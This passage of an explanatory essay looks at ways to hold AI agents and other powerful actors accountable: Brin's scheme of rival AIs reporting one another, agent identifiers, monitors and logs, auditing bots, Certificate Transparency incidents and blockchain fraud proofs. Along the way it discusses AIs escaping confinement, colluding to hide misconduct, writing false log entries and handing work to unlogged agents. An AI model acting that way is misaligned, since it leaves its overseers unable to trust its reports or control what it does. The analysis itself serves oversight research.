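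3. **Refusal to deal.** People, companies and other AIs turn away any AI that fails the check. An AI can lose its kernel through a legal process, or because the owner of the host computer disowns it. It then has to find another trusted host, offer a revised version of itself, or live as an outlaw.
4. **Rewards for exposure.** An AI that exposes wrongdoing by another gets more memory, more processing power or access to physical resources.

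Brin insists on hardware because he expects future AIs to forge any identity that consists only of code. He considered putting identities on a blockchain, but thought AIs might outgrow the theories that make blockchains look secure. He prefers refusal to deal over regulation because customers can react faster than parliaments. He expects rival reporting to keep working as AIs improve, because the AIs doing the reporting will improve too.

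In an update to *AIlien Minds*, his book on AI, Brin (2026) argues against relying on confinement. He says that isolating AIs on disconnected machines favours those that escape, and that these would become the ancestors of all later AIs. He would rather give AIs positive reasons to become accountable individuals. His argument applies only to AIs that can copy themselves after escaping, though a single escape by such an AI could be enough.

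### Courts, payments and refusals

Brin declines to describe the trial that would follow an accusation, saying he can't define courtroom procedure for "cybernetic immortals". This is a serious gap because rivals profit from false reports as well as true ones. He suggests rewarding an AI when its report has stopped something bad, but somebody still has to establish what the report stopped and whether it was bad. He also sees an advantage in not having to define offences in advance. That would let the rules cover new kinds of misconduct, but an accused AI couldn't show that it had followed the rules, and a rival could search its records for anything a judge might dislike.

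A reader of Brin's blog told him that competitive games need rules and referees. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) agreed and said that people use politics to work out such rules. That is sensible, but much of the appeal of the Wired essay was that the scheme wouldn't have to wait for slow human institutions.

Brin also doesn't say who would pay for the memory and processors handed over after each confirmed report. The public would gain a lot from honest AIs but owns few data centres. AI developers own or rent many, but they would be paying to have their own products exposed.

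It is also unclear who would receive the reward. Companies run today's agents, so the extra memory would go to the company whose agent made the report. That company might prefer to stay silent if the accused firm is a customer. The owner of the host computer would have even more control, since it could take away an AI's identity by disowning it. An AI that reported evidence against this owner could therefore become an outlaw.

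Brin says that people can enforce registration by refusing to deal with unregistered agents, despite the free-rider problem. This is too optimistic when most of the harm falls on others. Suppose an unregistered agent would save a hospital $5,000 a year, with a 1% chance of causing a loss of $200,000 to the hospital and $1 million to other people. The hospital's own expected loss is $2,000, so it saves money by hiring the agent, but the expected loss to everyone, including the hospital, is $12,000. Banks, insurers or the law could require registration, but someone would have to organise the banks and insurers or pass the law.

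### Would the AIs be rivals?

A kernel identifies the computer used to verify an AI, but it doesn't show that two AIs reach their judgments independently. A developer could register a hundred kernels and run the same model, with the same blind spots, behind each of them. It is also uncertain whether two copies would compete, or whether either would treat memory won by the other as a loss. Experiments described later, in which AI agents can report one another, give some evidence of how models behave.

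Brin accepts that AIs controlled by one corporation cannot be rivals, and his scheme is meant to encourage separate ones. But his 2026 update mentions a finding that makes it harder to establish that AIs are separate. When language models trained newer ones, some of their habits carried over in patterns that nobody could see in the training material, even though the older models had been instructed not to pass on a particular trait. Brin takes this as a sign that AI evolves around the limits its designers set. It also means that two models with different names may have more in common than their developers know.

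The first reader to comment on the update doubted that AIs are individuals. Each human runs on their own hardware, and Brin's solutions may not apply to an AI that doesn't. The kernel partly meets this objection by giving the AI a fixed address without confining its work to one machine. Guy Huntington, an identity consultant whom Brin cites in the Wired essay, has considered how a registry could handle software that spawns many copies, including copies that serve a larger whole as ants serve a colony. He assumes that a major institution would have to run the registry, but Brin doubts that regulation alone would be enough.

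Even truly separate AIs may not stay equal, because the rewards make the winners stronger. An AI that gains 10% more capacity from each successful report more than doubles its capacity after eight reports (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), and the extra capacity helps it find the next case. In his 2023 follow-up, Brin suggested keeping competition fair by letting AIs that grow large and behave well reproduce by splitting into smaller ones, though he said this part could be tricky. An AI that needs splitting may be strong enough to refuse. If it agrees, its offspring will probably start out as near-copies of one another, so splitting would bring back the problem of copies.

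Equal rivals can still collude. Like the two purchasing officers who each had evidence against the other, AIs that expect to deal with each other for years may gain more by staying silent about each other's misconduct than by collecting rewards for reporting it. Metro Silicon Valley's *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, an excerpt from Brin's 2026 book, quotes the former Google chief Eric Schmidt as expecting millions of agents to eventually start working together. Schmidt was talking about solving problems, but the same ability would also help agents hide them.

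Brin expects some AIs to cheat but doesn't think they would all conspire. A reader's comment below the 2023 follow-up quotes him saying that people assume a conspiracy because it is what they would do themselves. That may explain why people hold the belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is wrong, and the models of collusion don't rely on human instincts.

### Where humans fit in

Even if AIs did keep one another honest, humans might not benefit. In reply to Brin's earlier post, the futurist Michael Anissimov wrote that an AI might not care about an invitation to join human society. People respond to such invitations because of motives that evolved over millions of years in social groups, and an AI won't have those motives unless somebody works out how to build them in. The Foresight Institute answered that the plan doesn't depend on gratitude, because belonging to civilisation brings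 such large advantages that AIs would have no other rational choice.

However, these advantages might come mostly from other AIs. A group of AIs could trade, enforce contracts and punish fraud among themselves while ignoring what happened to people. Human companies similarly hold each other strictly to their contracts while all polluting the same river. Rival AIs would report whatever earns them a reward, so their reporting protects people only as long as people have a say in what is rewarded.

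In *Friendlier AI through politics*, a forum discussion of the same post, contributors pointed out that Brin also assumed AIs would compete politely under civil rules, and so would already refrain from attacking one another. One contributor argued that building such AIs would require solving much of the safety problem first. This objection is partly fair, but human rivals obey rules they would like to break because a police force or an alliance of others can stop them. AIs could restrain one another in the same way if no single one could defeat the rest, so here too the proposal depends on rough equality.

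Brin's own answers are mostly hopes. He wants humans to keep helping to define bad behaviour, and thinks a limited number of distinct AIs might become citizens with a vote. He also expects highly intelligent AIs to see that a competitive, accountable system serves their interests. He says that "there comes a point when you must trust your children", although rivalry was attractive because it would work without this kind of trust.

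Humans start with some leverage because they own the computers. While that lasts, they can decide which behavior to reward with more memory. They can also verify some reports of misconduct that they would never have discovered on their own. For example, an accountant cannot read a million transactions but can confirm that one payment went to the wrong account. Other reports, such as a warning that a rival's plan will do harm in ten years, would be much harder to judge.

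Brin bases his confidence on history, saying that only competition among elites, in arenas such as markets, courts and science, has ever restrained them. A contributor to the forum discussion objected that people understand their own checks and balances poorly, and pointed out that governments tend to decay into two-party systems, whereas a safe population of AIs would need more than two members.

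The opening chapter of *The Transparent Society* contains a better counterexample. Brin writes that nearly every new nation in Latin America copied the US constitution's checks and balances in the early nineteenth century, but none stayed consistently free. He concludes that the rules worked in North America only because a popular tradition of suspicion towards authority supported them. If he is right, rivalry among AIs would need a similar tradition behind it. Yet he dismisses built-in ethical codes because he thinks AIs would argue their way around them, and a habit of distrusting power is also a value that somebody would have to instil.

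### Identifiers, monitors and auditing bots

Other proposals depend less on AIs' goals. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses three measures for agents that a company, the deployer, runs for its users. It was written when agents still struggled with some simple tasks. Identifiers show that an agent is involved in an interaction, and possibly which one. Real-time monitoring flags or blocks bad behaviour. Activity logs record what the agent received and did, so that investigators can reconstruct events.

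The identifier resembles Brin's kernel, but it traces an agent to the people behind it. It can carry an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, the tools the agent may use, and its user, developer and deployer. If a regulator hears that an agent is running a financial scam, it can match the identifier on the transactions to a card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. Websites and banks can also turn away agents whose cards don't meet their security standards, which is a practical form of the refusal to deal that Brin proposes.

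A monitor suits clear rules, such as spending limits or a ban on certain tools, because it has to decide at once. It can also combine information about several agents. For example, prices that move together may be a warning sign that sellers are colluding, which no single price can prove. If an agent attempts an unusually large transaction, the deployer can pause it until the user approves, much as a bank suspends a card. Logs are better for harm that shows up late. A hiring agent's bias might emerge only after years, so the records may have to be kept after the agent is no longer in use. An append-only log, like the one that later sections describe for website certificates, would make the records harder to alter.

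These measures also have gaps. An agent can create other agents to do part of its work, and Chan and colleagues noted that there were no methods for determining when it had done so. This is a problem for Brin's proposal too, since a registered AI could delegate misconduct to an unregistered one. People can also run freely available models on their own computers, with no deployer to monitor them. Companies that rent out computing power might notice large operations of this kind, but small ones would be easy to miss. Deployers also have a conflict of interest, because they are monitoring their own products and paying customers.

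The other drawback is the risk to privacy. If agents handle a person's shopping, post and finances, their logs amount to a record of that person's life, which governments or deployers could misuse. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting more data where the risk is higher and giving each party only the access it needs. They call for more research into the measures and do not recommend introducing them immediately. Schneier's objection also applies here, because the logs would expose ordinary users to organisations far more powerful than they are.

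In *Open Watchbot Transparency*, a working draft, Trestman proposes that independent AI agents do the monitoring. These auditing bots would run on open-source code, which anyone can read and help improve, and the audited company could neither design nor control them. Some would work inside the company with access to confidential data. They would give its managers a detailed report and publish a version with the secrets removed. Companies could adopt the scheme without waiting for a law.

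Trestman also proposes that AI companies fund the bots as part of the cost of doing business. This may leave the bots dependent on the companies they inspect, unless the money passes through a common fund. With open code, a company could also run the same bot privately and adjust its conduct until the bot found nothing. The draft lists further unsolved problems, including who is liable when a bot misses something and whether a service must stop when no bot is available. If it must stop, an attacker could shut down the service by overloading its bots.

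In 2025, Nenad Tomasev and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed keeping agents in markets that are partly or wholly sealed off from the human economy. Market rules would govern how the agents deal with each other, backed by audit records, reputations and oversight. This keeps the competition Brin wants and adds the referee he left out. But whoever runs such a market would hold a great deal of power and would also need to be monitored.

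## Certificate Transparency: a public log of who vouches for websites

Nobody has tried Brin's scheme, but for more than a decade a system based on exposure has been checking the organisations that vouch for websites. When someone opens a bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site sends a certificate, a small file stating that a particular cryptographic key belongs to the bank's domain name. An organisation called a certificate authority issues and signs the file, and the browser accepts it if it trusts that authority. Browsers trust hundreds of authorities, and in general any of them can issue a certificate for any website. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, calls each authority a single point of failure.

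In June 2011 an intruder broke into the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and on 10 July issued the first false certificate. Fox-IT's investigation report, *Black Tulip* (2012), lists 531 false certificates and says there may have been more. One covered every address ending in .google.com. Attackers used it to place themselves between Google and its users, probably by corrupting the directories that translate website names into network addresses. Most browsers accepted the certificate's signature as valid and gave no warning, so the attackers could read traffic or collect passwords. Requests to check the certificate came from about 298,000 network addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

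DigiNotar, which later went bankrupt, noticed the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but according to ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip*, it did not immediately tell its customers or the government. It also missed the Google certificate, which stayed in use until somebody posted its contents publicly on 28 August. DigiNotar's log files were on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering, so the absence of a suspicious entry did not prove that nothing had happened.

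Google could have recognised the false certificate at once, because Google had never ordered it. But it had no way to know the certificate existed.

### From issuer to domain owner

The attack prompted engineers to design Certificate Transparency, which works in five steps.

1. The authority sends a draft of the certificate to several append-only logs. Different organisations run them, including Google, Cloudflare and Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority.
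2. Each log returns a signed, dated promise to publish the entry within a set time, usually 24 hours.
3. The authority copies these promises into the finished certificate and gives it to the website.
4. The visitor's browser looks for the promises. Under Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate valid for up to 180 days needs promises from two logs and a longer-lived one needs three. At least two different organisations must run those logs. If the promises are missing, Chrome rejects the certificate.
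5. Monitors, which are services that copy the logs as they grow, search the new entries for their customers' domain names and send alerts.

Certificate Transparency doesn't prevent an authority from issuing a false certificate. An intruder like the one who broke into DigiNotar could still make one, but browsers would reject it unless it was published in the logs. Brin hoped that customers would refuse to deal with unregistered AIs, whereas here the browser refuses on behalf of users, who don't need to know the logs exist.

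The arrangement also avoids much of the volunteer's dilemma, because nobody has to read a whole log for the public good. Each domain owner has a private reason to look for certificates in their own name, and usually only the owner knows which ones are genuine. The drawback is that nothing in a certificate proves that the domain owner didn't ask for it, whereas a log operator who deletes an entry leaves cryptographic proof of the deletion, as *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) explains.

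### Proving that an entry is there

Checking a log by downloading every entry takes a lot of computing resources. *Analyzing Compliance and Complications of Integrating Internationalized X.509 Certificates* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) drew on a collection of more than 70 billion certificates. The logs therefore arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. The tree depends on a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint called a hash, 32 bytes long in these logs. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

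Suppose a log holds four certificates, A, B, C and D. The log software hashes each one to get a, b, c and d. It hashes a and b together to get ab, then c and d together to get cd. Finally, it hashes ab and cd together to get abcd, the root of the tree, which the operator signs and publishes.

To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies only d and ab. The person checking already has C and hashes it to get c. Combining c with d gives cd, and combining ab with cd should give the signed root. If C were not in the tree, the result would not match that root.

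Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof that it contains a given entry. For a log of 2³⁰ entries, or about 1.07 billion, the proof takes 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, 960 bytes in total. A single tree of 70 billion entries would need 37 hashes.

A similar calculation shows whether the operator has changed earlier entries. Suppose the log grows to eight certificates, and efgh is the combined hash of the four new ones. The new root is the hash of abcd and efgh. Someone who kept the old root, abcd, needs only efgh to compute the new one. If the operator has secretly replaced B, the left half of the tree no longer hashes to abcd, so the computed root won't match the one the operator published.

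### Logs with two histories

A dishonest operator could keep two trees, one with a false certificate for a bank and one without it, and show the bank's monitor only the second. Both trees grow correctly, so every reader's append-only check succeeds. Readers can detect the deception by comparing the roots they have received, which engineers call gossip. If two readers have different roots for a tree of the same size, the operator has signed two contradictory histories, and anyone can verify the signatures. Google does much of the comparing itself and, under Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* rules for log operators, tests whether each log is "consistent from every point of view".

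An operator might also sign a promise to log a certificate and then leave it out of every tree. All readers would see the same root, so comparing roots would not reveal the omission. Only someone who holds the promise and looks for the entry can catch this. Browsers hold the promises, but none of those Treitz examined requests a proof from the log, partly because the request would show the log operator which sites a person visits. Instead, Chrome sends Google a random sample of promises from users who have opted in, and Google looks for the entries.

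Treitz used software to search a mathematical model of the system for attacks. Without extra checks, the system could reliably identify the guilty party only if the log was honest. With Chrome's audits added, it could do so even if the log was dishonest, but adding gossip did not achieve this. In practice, the audits cover only a sample, so an attack on a handful of people could still go undetected.

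### Symantec loses the browsers' trust

*Google Chrome to Distrust Symantec-Issued Web Certificates* (HTML Goodies, 2017) recounts that in 2015 Google discovered a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it. *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates* (Böck, 2017) reports that more unrequested certificates, for other domains, came to light in January 2017. By March, according to CircleID (2017), the Chrome team had concluded that Symantec had improperly issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec strongly objected to Google's response.

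According to gHacks' *Google*, Google's main complaint was that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight. Google planned for Chrome to reject Symantec's older certificates from March 2018 and the rest a few versions later. The schedule was meant to leave time to move to new infrastructure run by independent partners while Symantec modernised its own, according to Silicon Republic's *Google finalises plans to distrust Symantec certificates* (2017). By the time Google announced the final schedule, Symantec had sold its certificate business to the rival authority DigiCert, as The SSL Store's *Official* (2017) noted.

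Treitz counts the case as a success for Certificate Transparency because the logs contained false certificates, though the logs only prompted the investigation that produced the figure of 30,000. Google was also in an unusual position, since it owned the domain on the first certificate, ran the investigation and imposed the sanction through its own browser. *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, observes that only browser makers can act against an authority that the logs expose. A small business in Google's place could have reported the certificate but would have depended on a browser maker to act.

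The logs have since made the sanction easier to use. Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) describes a phase-out in which the browser keeps accepting an authority's existing certificates until they expire but rejects any issued after a cut-off date. Chrome dates each certificate by the logs' signed promises, so the authority can't evade the cut-off by backdating. Websites have time to switch to another authority, while the distrusted one loses new business. This threat is more believable than sudden removal, which would break thousands of sites whose owners had done nothing wrong.

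### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

The internet company Cloudflare runs a free service at the network address 1.1.1.1 that translates website names into addresses for millions of devices. Anyone impersonating the service could send those devices to the wrong addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission and entered them in the public logs. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) quotes Fina's explanation that it entered the wrong address during internal tests.

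Fina revoked some of the certificates within minutes but left others in force for weeks or months. Nobody reported them publicly until 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued, when someone posted about them on the forum Hacker News. Cloudflare then received two reports through its channel for security problems, but its staff misjudged both. They began to act on 3 September, after a report on a public mailing list. Youfu Zhang noted in a separate public report that day, *Incident Report* (2025), that three of the certificates were still valid. After Cloudflare responded, Microsoft began blocking the certificates that evening, and Fina had revoked them all by the next morning.

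Few organisations were better placed to notice than Cloudflare, which operates logs and runs a monitor that warns its customers about unexpected certificates. But the monitor didn't raise alerts for certificates that listed a numerical address. Cloudflare also lacked filters good enough to pick out suspicious entries among its huge number of routine ones, and because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its own domains.

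Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one". Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most programs that look up addresses through 1.1.1.1 don't, so Fina could have kept the certificates out of the logs without those programs rejecting them. Fina was on Microsoft's list of trusted authorities but not on those of Chrome, Mozilla, Apple or Android. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse but could not verify Fina's statement that it had destroyed the private keys.

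Ristic (2026) points out in *The Certificate Transparency Visibility Gap* that the industry's Baseline Requirements, the main rules for issuing certificates, still don't require logging. According to DigiCert (2026), Chrome set a deadline of 15 June 2026 for authorities to log all their website certificates. That rule applies only to authorities Chrome trusts, so it would not have covered Fina.

### What monitors miss

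Too many alerts can be as bad as none, because people may stop reading them. Yang and Nakarikanti report in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* that Cloudflare's monitor covers more than 650,000 customer domains. A certificate can renew six times a year, so the owner of 50 sites might get 300 alerts a year, nearly all of them routine. One customer turned the service off and admitted they no longer read the alerts. The industry has voted to cut the maximum lifetime of certificates to 47 days by 2029, which will make renewals more frequent.

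Cloudflare now suppresses an alert if the certificate's key matches one in its own order records, so the remaining alerts are more likely to deserve attention. However, anyone who broke into the ordering system could obtain certificates that raised no alert.

A monitor may also fail to find a certificate that is in the logs. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared six monitors' answers to queries about nearly 4,000 domains. The queries ran for 52 days in early 2020 and returned 964,050 different certificates.

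| Monitor | Missed at some point | Never returned | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | 0% | Delays of up to 6 days |
| Google | 9.9% | 2.1% | Delays of up to 2 days |
| Censys | 21.4% | 0.3% | Delays of up to 15 days |
| SSLMate | 32.2% | 0% | Queries that ended in an error message |
| Entrust | 64.5% | 53.7% | A limit of 5,000 results per query |
| Facebook | 65.7% | 39.9% | Faults when results ran to several pages |

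An earlier study had found that monitors left out between 12.6% and 52.3% of certificates. When Kimura (2023), in *Reliability of Monitors*, asked an industry forum about this finding, SSLMate's founder, Andrew Ayer, disputed the method, saying that the researchers had read only the first page of longer answers and could not name one valid certificate that his service had missed. Ayer has a commercial interest in defending SSLMate, but the 2020 trial partly supports him: SSLMate eventually returned everything, and most of its failures came with an error message. Without that message, a domain owner who received an incomplete list would have no reason to try again.

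Some gaps in monitors' searches could help an attacker. Entrust's search used to distinguish capital from small letters, so a false certificate for "WwW.fAceBoOK.cOm" would not have appeared in a search for the usual spelling. Entrust had closed its search service for trusted certificates by 2025. That year, Zhang and colleagues found that all five monitors they tested ignored capitalization, but some still mishandled unusual characters. The researchers found no sign that anyone had exploited this.

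Sun and colleagues propose sending the same query to several monitors and investigating any differences. A domain owner could also test a monitor by ordering an extra certificate for their own site, without telling the monitor, and checking whether an alert arrives. This would be an inexpensive version of the planted violations that Rahman recommends.

### The logs in 2026

The security newsletter publisher Feisty Duck reported that logs run by five organisations held most of the world's certificates, and that operators constantly struggled with databases, storage limits and failures. Operators have been moving to a newer design, the static log, which publishes the tree as ordinary files. Aas (2025) said in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that Let's Encrypt would shut its older logs on 28 February 2026.

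When the log format changes, monitors that have not updated their software may be unable to read the new logs. Partly for this reason, Chrome at first required every certificate to carry a promise from at least one log in the older format. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping the requirement after many major monitors reported that they could read the new logs, and Chrome's policy no longer lists it.

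A planned replacement, the Merkle Tree Certificate, would close the gap between promising a log entry and publishing it. Each certificate includes the proof that it is in the log, so it cannot exist outside one. ISRG, the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, planned a test service for late 2026 and a production-ready one for 2027. Google favours the format largely because signatures that resist quantum computers are large, and a short proof can replace a chain of them. Readers of the log will still need to check that they all see the same tree.

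### Tamper-evident logs for AI agents

In 2025 and 2026, developers began to apply these techniques to AI agents. Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent takes a million actions a year. The software around it records each request, quotation and payment in a Merkle tree and sends the signed root to the hospital's auditor every hour. If the company running the agent later deletes an entry, the tree no longer matches the roots the auditor holds. The company can alter without detection only what it has recorded since the last root. If the roots stayed on the company's own servers, as DigiNotar's log files did, whoever controlled those servers could rebuild the tree and sign it again.

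The tree also lets the hospital disclose one entry while keeping the contents of the others private. In a dispute over an order, it can show a supplier that order's entry and the 20 hashes (640 bytes) needed to prove the entry is in the log. This partly addresses the worry that agents' logs expose too much about the people the agents serve.

The auditor can prove that an entry existed by a certain time and that nobody has changed it since, but the entry may have been false from the start. If the agent writes that it compared five quotations when it read only one, the log will preserve that false statement. Entries written by the payment system or the mail server are harder for the agent to falsify.

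The tree doesn't contain actions that nobody logged. Browsers reduce this problem for certificates by rejecting any that lack the logs' promises. The hospital's bank could similarly refuse a payment that came without a receipt from the log, but this works only for actions that have to pass through such a checkpoint. The agent might still message a supplier through an outside service, or hand part of the job to another agent that keeps no log. Other people's records can reveal some of the gaps, for instance when an invoice arrives for an order that isn't in the log.

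Even a complete and truthful log may not reveal misconduct. Google could recognise a false certificate because it knew which ones it had ordered, but nobody has a list of what the purchasing agent should have done. An order for gloves at 12 cents looks normal until someone checks what the other suppliers were charging.

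## Blockchain fraud proofs: paying strangers to check

Usually only a domain's owner can tell whether a certificate for it is genuine. On some blockchains, however, anyone can detect a false record by computing the correct result, because the rules and inputs are public. The remaining problem is getting someone to do the computation.

Ethereum is a blockchain that records payments and runs programs. Thousands of computers repeat every calculation, which makes the results hard to corrupt but slow and expensive to produce. A rollup does the calculations outside Ethereum. Its operator collects transactions, works out everyone's new balance, and posts the transactions to Ethereum with a fingerprint of the result.

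In an optimistic rollup, Ethereum accepts this result without proof unless someone objects. *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which anyone can challenge a result within a fixed period. If the challenge succeeds, a program on Ethereum reverses the result and typically takes the deposit of whoever posted it. On Arbitrum One, one of the two largest optimistic rollups, the period is 6.4 days. *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the minimum deposit there at 3,600 ether, Ethereum's currency. Customers moving money back to Ethereum have to wait until the period ends.

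A false result could let the operator take everything its customers have deposited. One honest checker with enough money to finish a dispute can prevent that, even if all the others are lazy or corrupt.

### Forty halvings

Suppose the calculation takes 2⁴⁰ steps, about 1.1 trillion, and a challenger disputes the outcome. Ethereum can't rerun the whole calculation, but it can rerun a single step. The two sides agree on the starting balances and disagree on the final ones, so they search for a step where they agree on the input but not the result.

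The operator posts a fingerprint of the balances halfway through, at about step 550 billion. If the challenger calculates the same fingerprint, the error must be in the second half; otherwise, there is an error in the first half. The challenger picks the half to dispute, and the operator posts a fingerprint from the midpoint of that half. After 10 halvings about a billion steps remain, after 20 about a million, and after 40 a single step. The program on Ethereum runs that step and declares a winner.

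An honest challenger can always catch a lying operator, because the disputed stretch always begins with correct balances and ends with wrong ones. Some step in between must introduce the error, and the challenger always chooses the half that contains it. If the challenger is lying and the operator is honest, the operator posts true midpoints, so the last step turns out to be correct whichever half the challenger picks. The loser forfeits a deposit, which makes a false report expensive without anyone having to judge the accuser's motives.

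*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes how Arbitrum sped this up by cutting the disputed stretch into many pieces each round. With 32 pieces, 8 rounds replace 40. Each side also has a chess clock that runs during its turn, and it loses if its clock runs out.

The clocks allow about a week, mainly because an attacker might pay Ethereum's block makers to leave out the defender's moves. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that a defender must post at most about 60 moves, and that a week contains about 50,000 blocks. Around 1,000 of those come from block makers who use the default software to choose transactions. To keep a move out of one of these blocks, the attacker would have to outbid the defender for nearly all its space.

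### The verifier's dilemma

Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named the verifier's dilemma. They studied blockchains where miners compete to add the next block of transactions and are also expected to check one another's blocks. Checking earns nothing and takes time away from the competition, so a miner who cares only about money accepts other miners' blocks without checking them.

In July 2015, for example, invalid versions of Bitcoin's ledger persisted because a large share of miners were building on blocks they had not verified. *SPV Mining reveals a problematic incentive issue* (Wilcox, 2015) blamed the lack of any reward for verifying.

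Rollups face the same problem as the inspection game, because checkers who are paid only for catching false claims earn nothing once they have deterred such claims. The forum post *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard* summarizes the argument as "If cops are paid per crime solved, there will be no police."

Edward Felten is a computer scientist at Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum. His 2023 paper with Mamageishvili, *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, puts figures on the dilemma. Checking a claim costs $1. The operator deposits $1 million, which goes to a checker who proves the claim false. The checker deposits $100,000 and loses it if a false claim gets through. The rollup holds $1 billion, and a successful cheat can steal all of it.

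Unlike the hospital's colleague in accounts, a checker here who doesn't check also has something to lose. A false claim makes a difference of $1.1 million to the checker, so a $1 check is worthwhile only if at least one claim in 1.1 million is false. Cheating is worth the risk to the operator only if at least one false claim in about 1,000 gets past the checker. In the stable outcome, both rates are exactly at these thresholds, so the operator lies once in 1.1 million claims and the checker examines 99.9% of all claims. The expected theft is about 91 cents per claim, slightly less than the cost of a check.

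If several checkers share the operator's deposit when they catch a false claim, the figures change.

| Checkers | Each one checks | Nobody checks | False claims per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| 6 | 68.3% | 0.1% | 4.1 |
| 12 | 43.7% | 0.1% | 5.3 |

The operator lies nearly six times as often with twelve checkers as with one, because each checker can expect only a share of the prize. Mamageishvili and Felten therefore recommend having as few checkers as possible, with some spares in case one goes offline.

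That advice leaves out bribery. A lone checker who stays silent gives up $1.1 million, which an operator about to take $1 billion can easily pay. By the earlier rule for bribes, the operator would find bribery unprofitable only if it had to pay more than 900 such checkers. Letting anyone challenge is a cheaper protection, since the operator can't bribe people it doesn't know about.

Larger deposits don't solve the problem either. If the operator has to deposit $10 million, it lies about a ninth as often, but the checker looks less often too, and a successful theft becomes slightly more likely (9.8 chances in ten billion per claim, up from 9.1).

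The model gives the checker the whole deposit. Real protocols pay out only part of it, because otherwise an operator who was about to be caught could have an accomplice challenge first and win the money back. Arbitrum gives successful challengers 1% of the cheat's funds, according to the newsletter Bankless. With a $1 million deposit that is $10,000, and the model then predicts one false claim in 10,000 for a checker with no deposit of their own. *Hollow Victory* (2025) argues that even a dispute that runs smoothly can reward honest checkers so poorly that a cheat can keep its own costs down.

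Mamageishvili and Felten expect real rollups to be safer than those in the model because some checkers act out of altruism or care about their reputation.

### Keeping checkers at work

Truebit, a project founded by Luu's co-author Jason Teutsch, planted errors, much as Rahman's restaurant owner secretly takes money from her own till. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) explains that the protocol forces the solver to submit a wrong answer about once in every thousand tasks. A checker who reports it wins a jackpot. If a check costs $1, the jackpot must be at least $1,000, and more if several checkers may share it. Any cap on the jackpot therefore limits how demanding the tasks can be.

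Checkers could defeat the scheme by having one of them do the work and tell the others. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposed replacing the planted errors with a proof that each party had done the calculation independently. Planted errors also suit rollups less well, because every false claim, real or planted, delays customers' withdrawals. With the deposits above, one planted error in 1.1 million claims would be enough in theory. But if the operator posts a claim every hour, that is one planted error every 125 years, and checkers are unlikely to stay alert for something so rare.

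Mamageishvili and Felten would instead require checkers to prove now and then that they have done the work. The operator publishes a random puzzle with each claim. A checker combines the puzzle with a private key and the correct result of the calculation, and has to respond only if the number this produces falls below a threshold. A checker who hasn't worked out the result can't tell whether they have to respond.

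If a response is due for 1% of claims and a checker who gets it wrong loses a $100,000 deposit, staying idle costs an average of $1,000 per claim and saves $1 on checking. Checking every claim is therefore the best choice even if no operator ever lies. To cover the checking and 5% interest on the deposit, the rollup would have to pay about $157 for each correct response, plus the cost of posting it. With hourly claims, this comes to nearly $14,000 a year per checker, which is little for a system holding $1 billion.

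The operator reports checkers who respond wrongly and receives half of what they forfeit. This could tempt the operator to make false accusations, so the program on Ethereum verifies each accusation and ignores it if the operator's own claim turns out to be false.

Such tests show that a checker has the result, but the checker may have got it from someone else. Anchuri and colleagues, also mostly from Offchain Labs, examine this problem for schemes that pay people simply for being on watch. One operator can register a hundred identities, do the calculation once and collect a hundred rewards, leaving the rollup with only one actual watcher.

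Their model compares the cost c of running a checking computer with the extra cost d of each additional identity. If total rewards don't fall as identities join, the number of independent operators, each with a single identity, can't exceed 1 + 2d/c. When a new identity is cheap, an existing operator can take more of the reward by registering again than a newcomer can by buying a computer. Anchuri and colleagues measured d at $0.91 an hour for Arbitrum One, enough to support only two independent operators. Requiring a proof over 16 times as much data would raise d enough to support 29, but everyone would then use computing power only to make false identities expensive. Shrinking the total reward once too many identities had joined would support 30 at the original cost. An operator could still sell its work to another under either change, although the sale may not be worth the cost of sending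 the data.

Parties with their own money in the rollup may check without being paid. Hourly checks at $1 each cost $8,760 a year, which is worthwhile for a fund with $10 million on deposit if they remove even a 0.1% annual chance of losing it all. But other large depositors can then leave the checking to the fund. A firm that pays customers out early and then waits for the rollup's money has a stronger incentive, because it couldn't share the loss from a false result. The forum post *Optimistic Rollup is not secure enough than you think* accepts that small rollups can rely on altruism but argues that larger ones need explicit rewards for checking. That seems right, because larger deposits give thieves more to steal but probably don't make people more willing to check for free.

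### Delay attacks and BoLD

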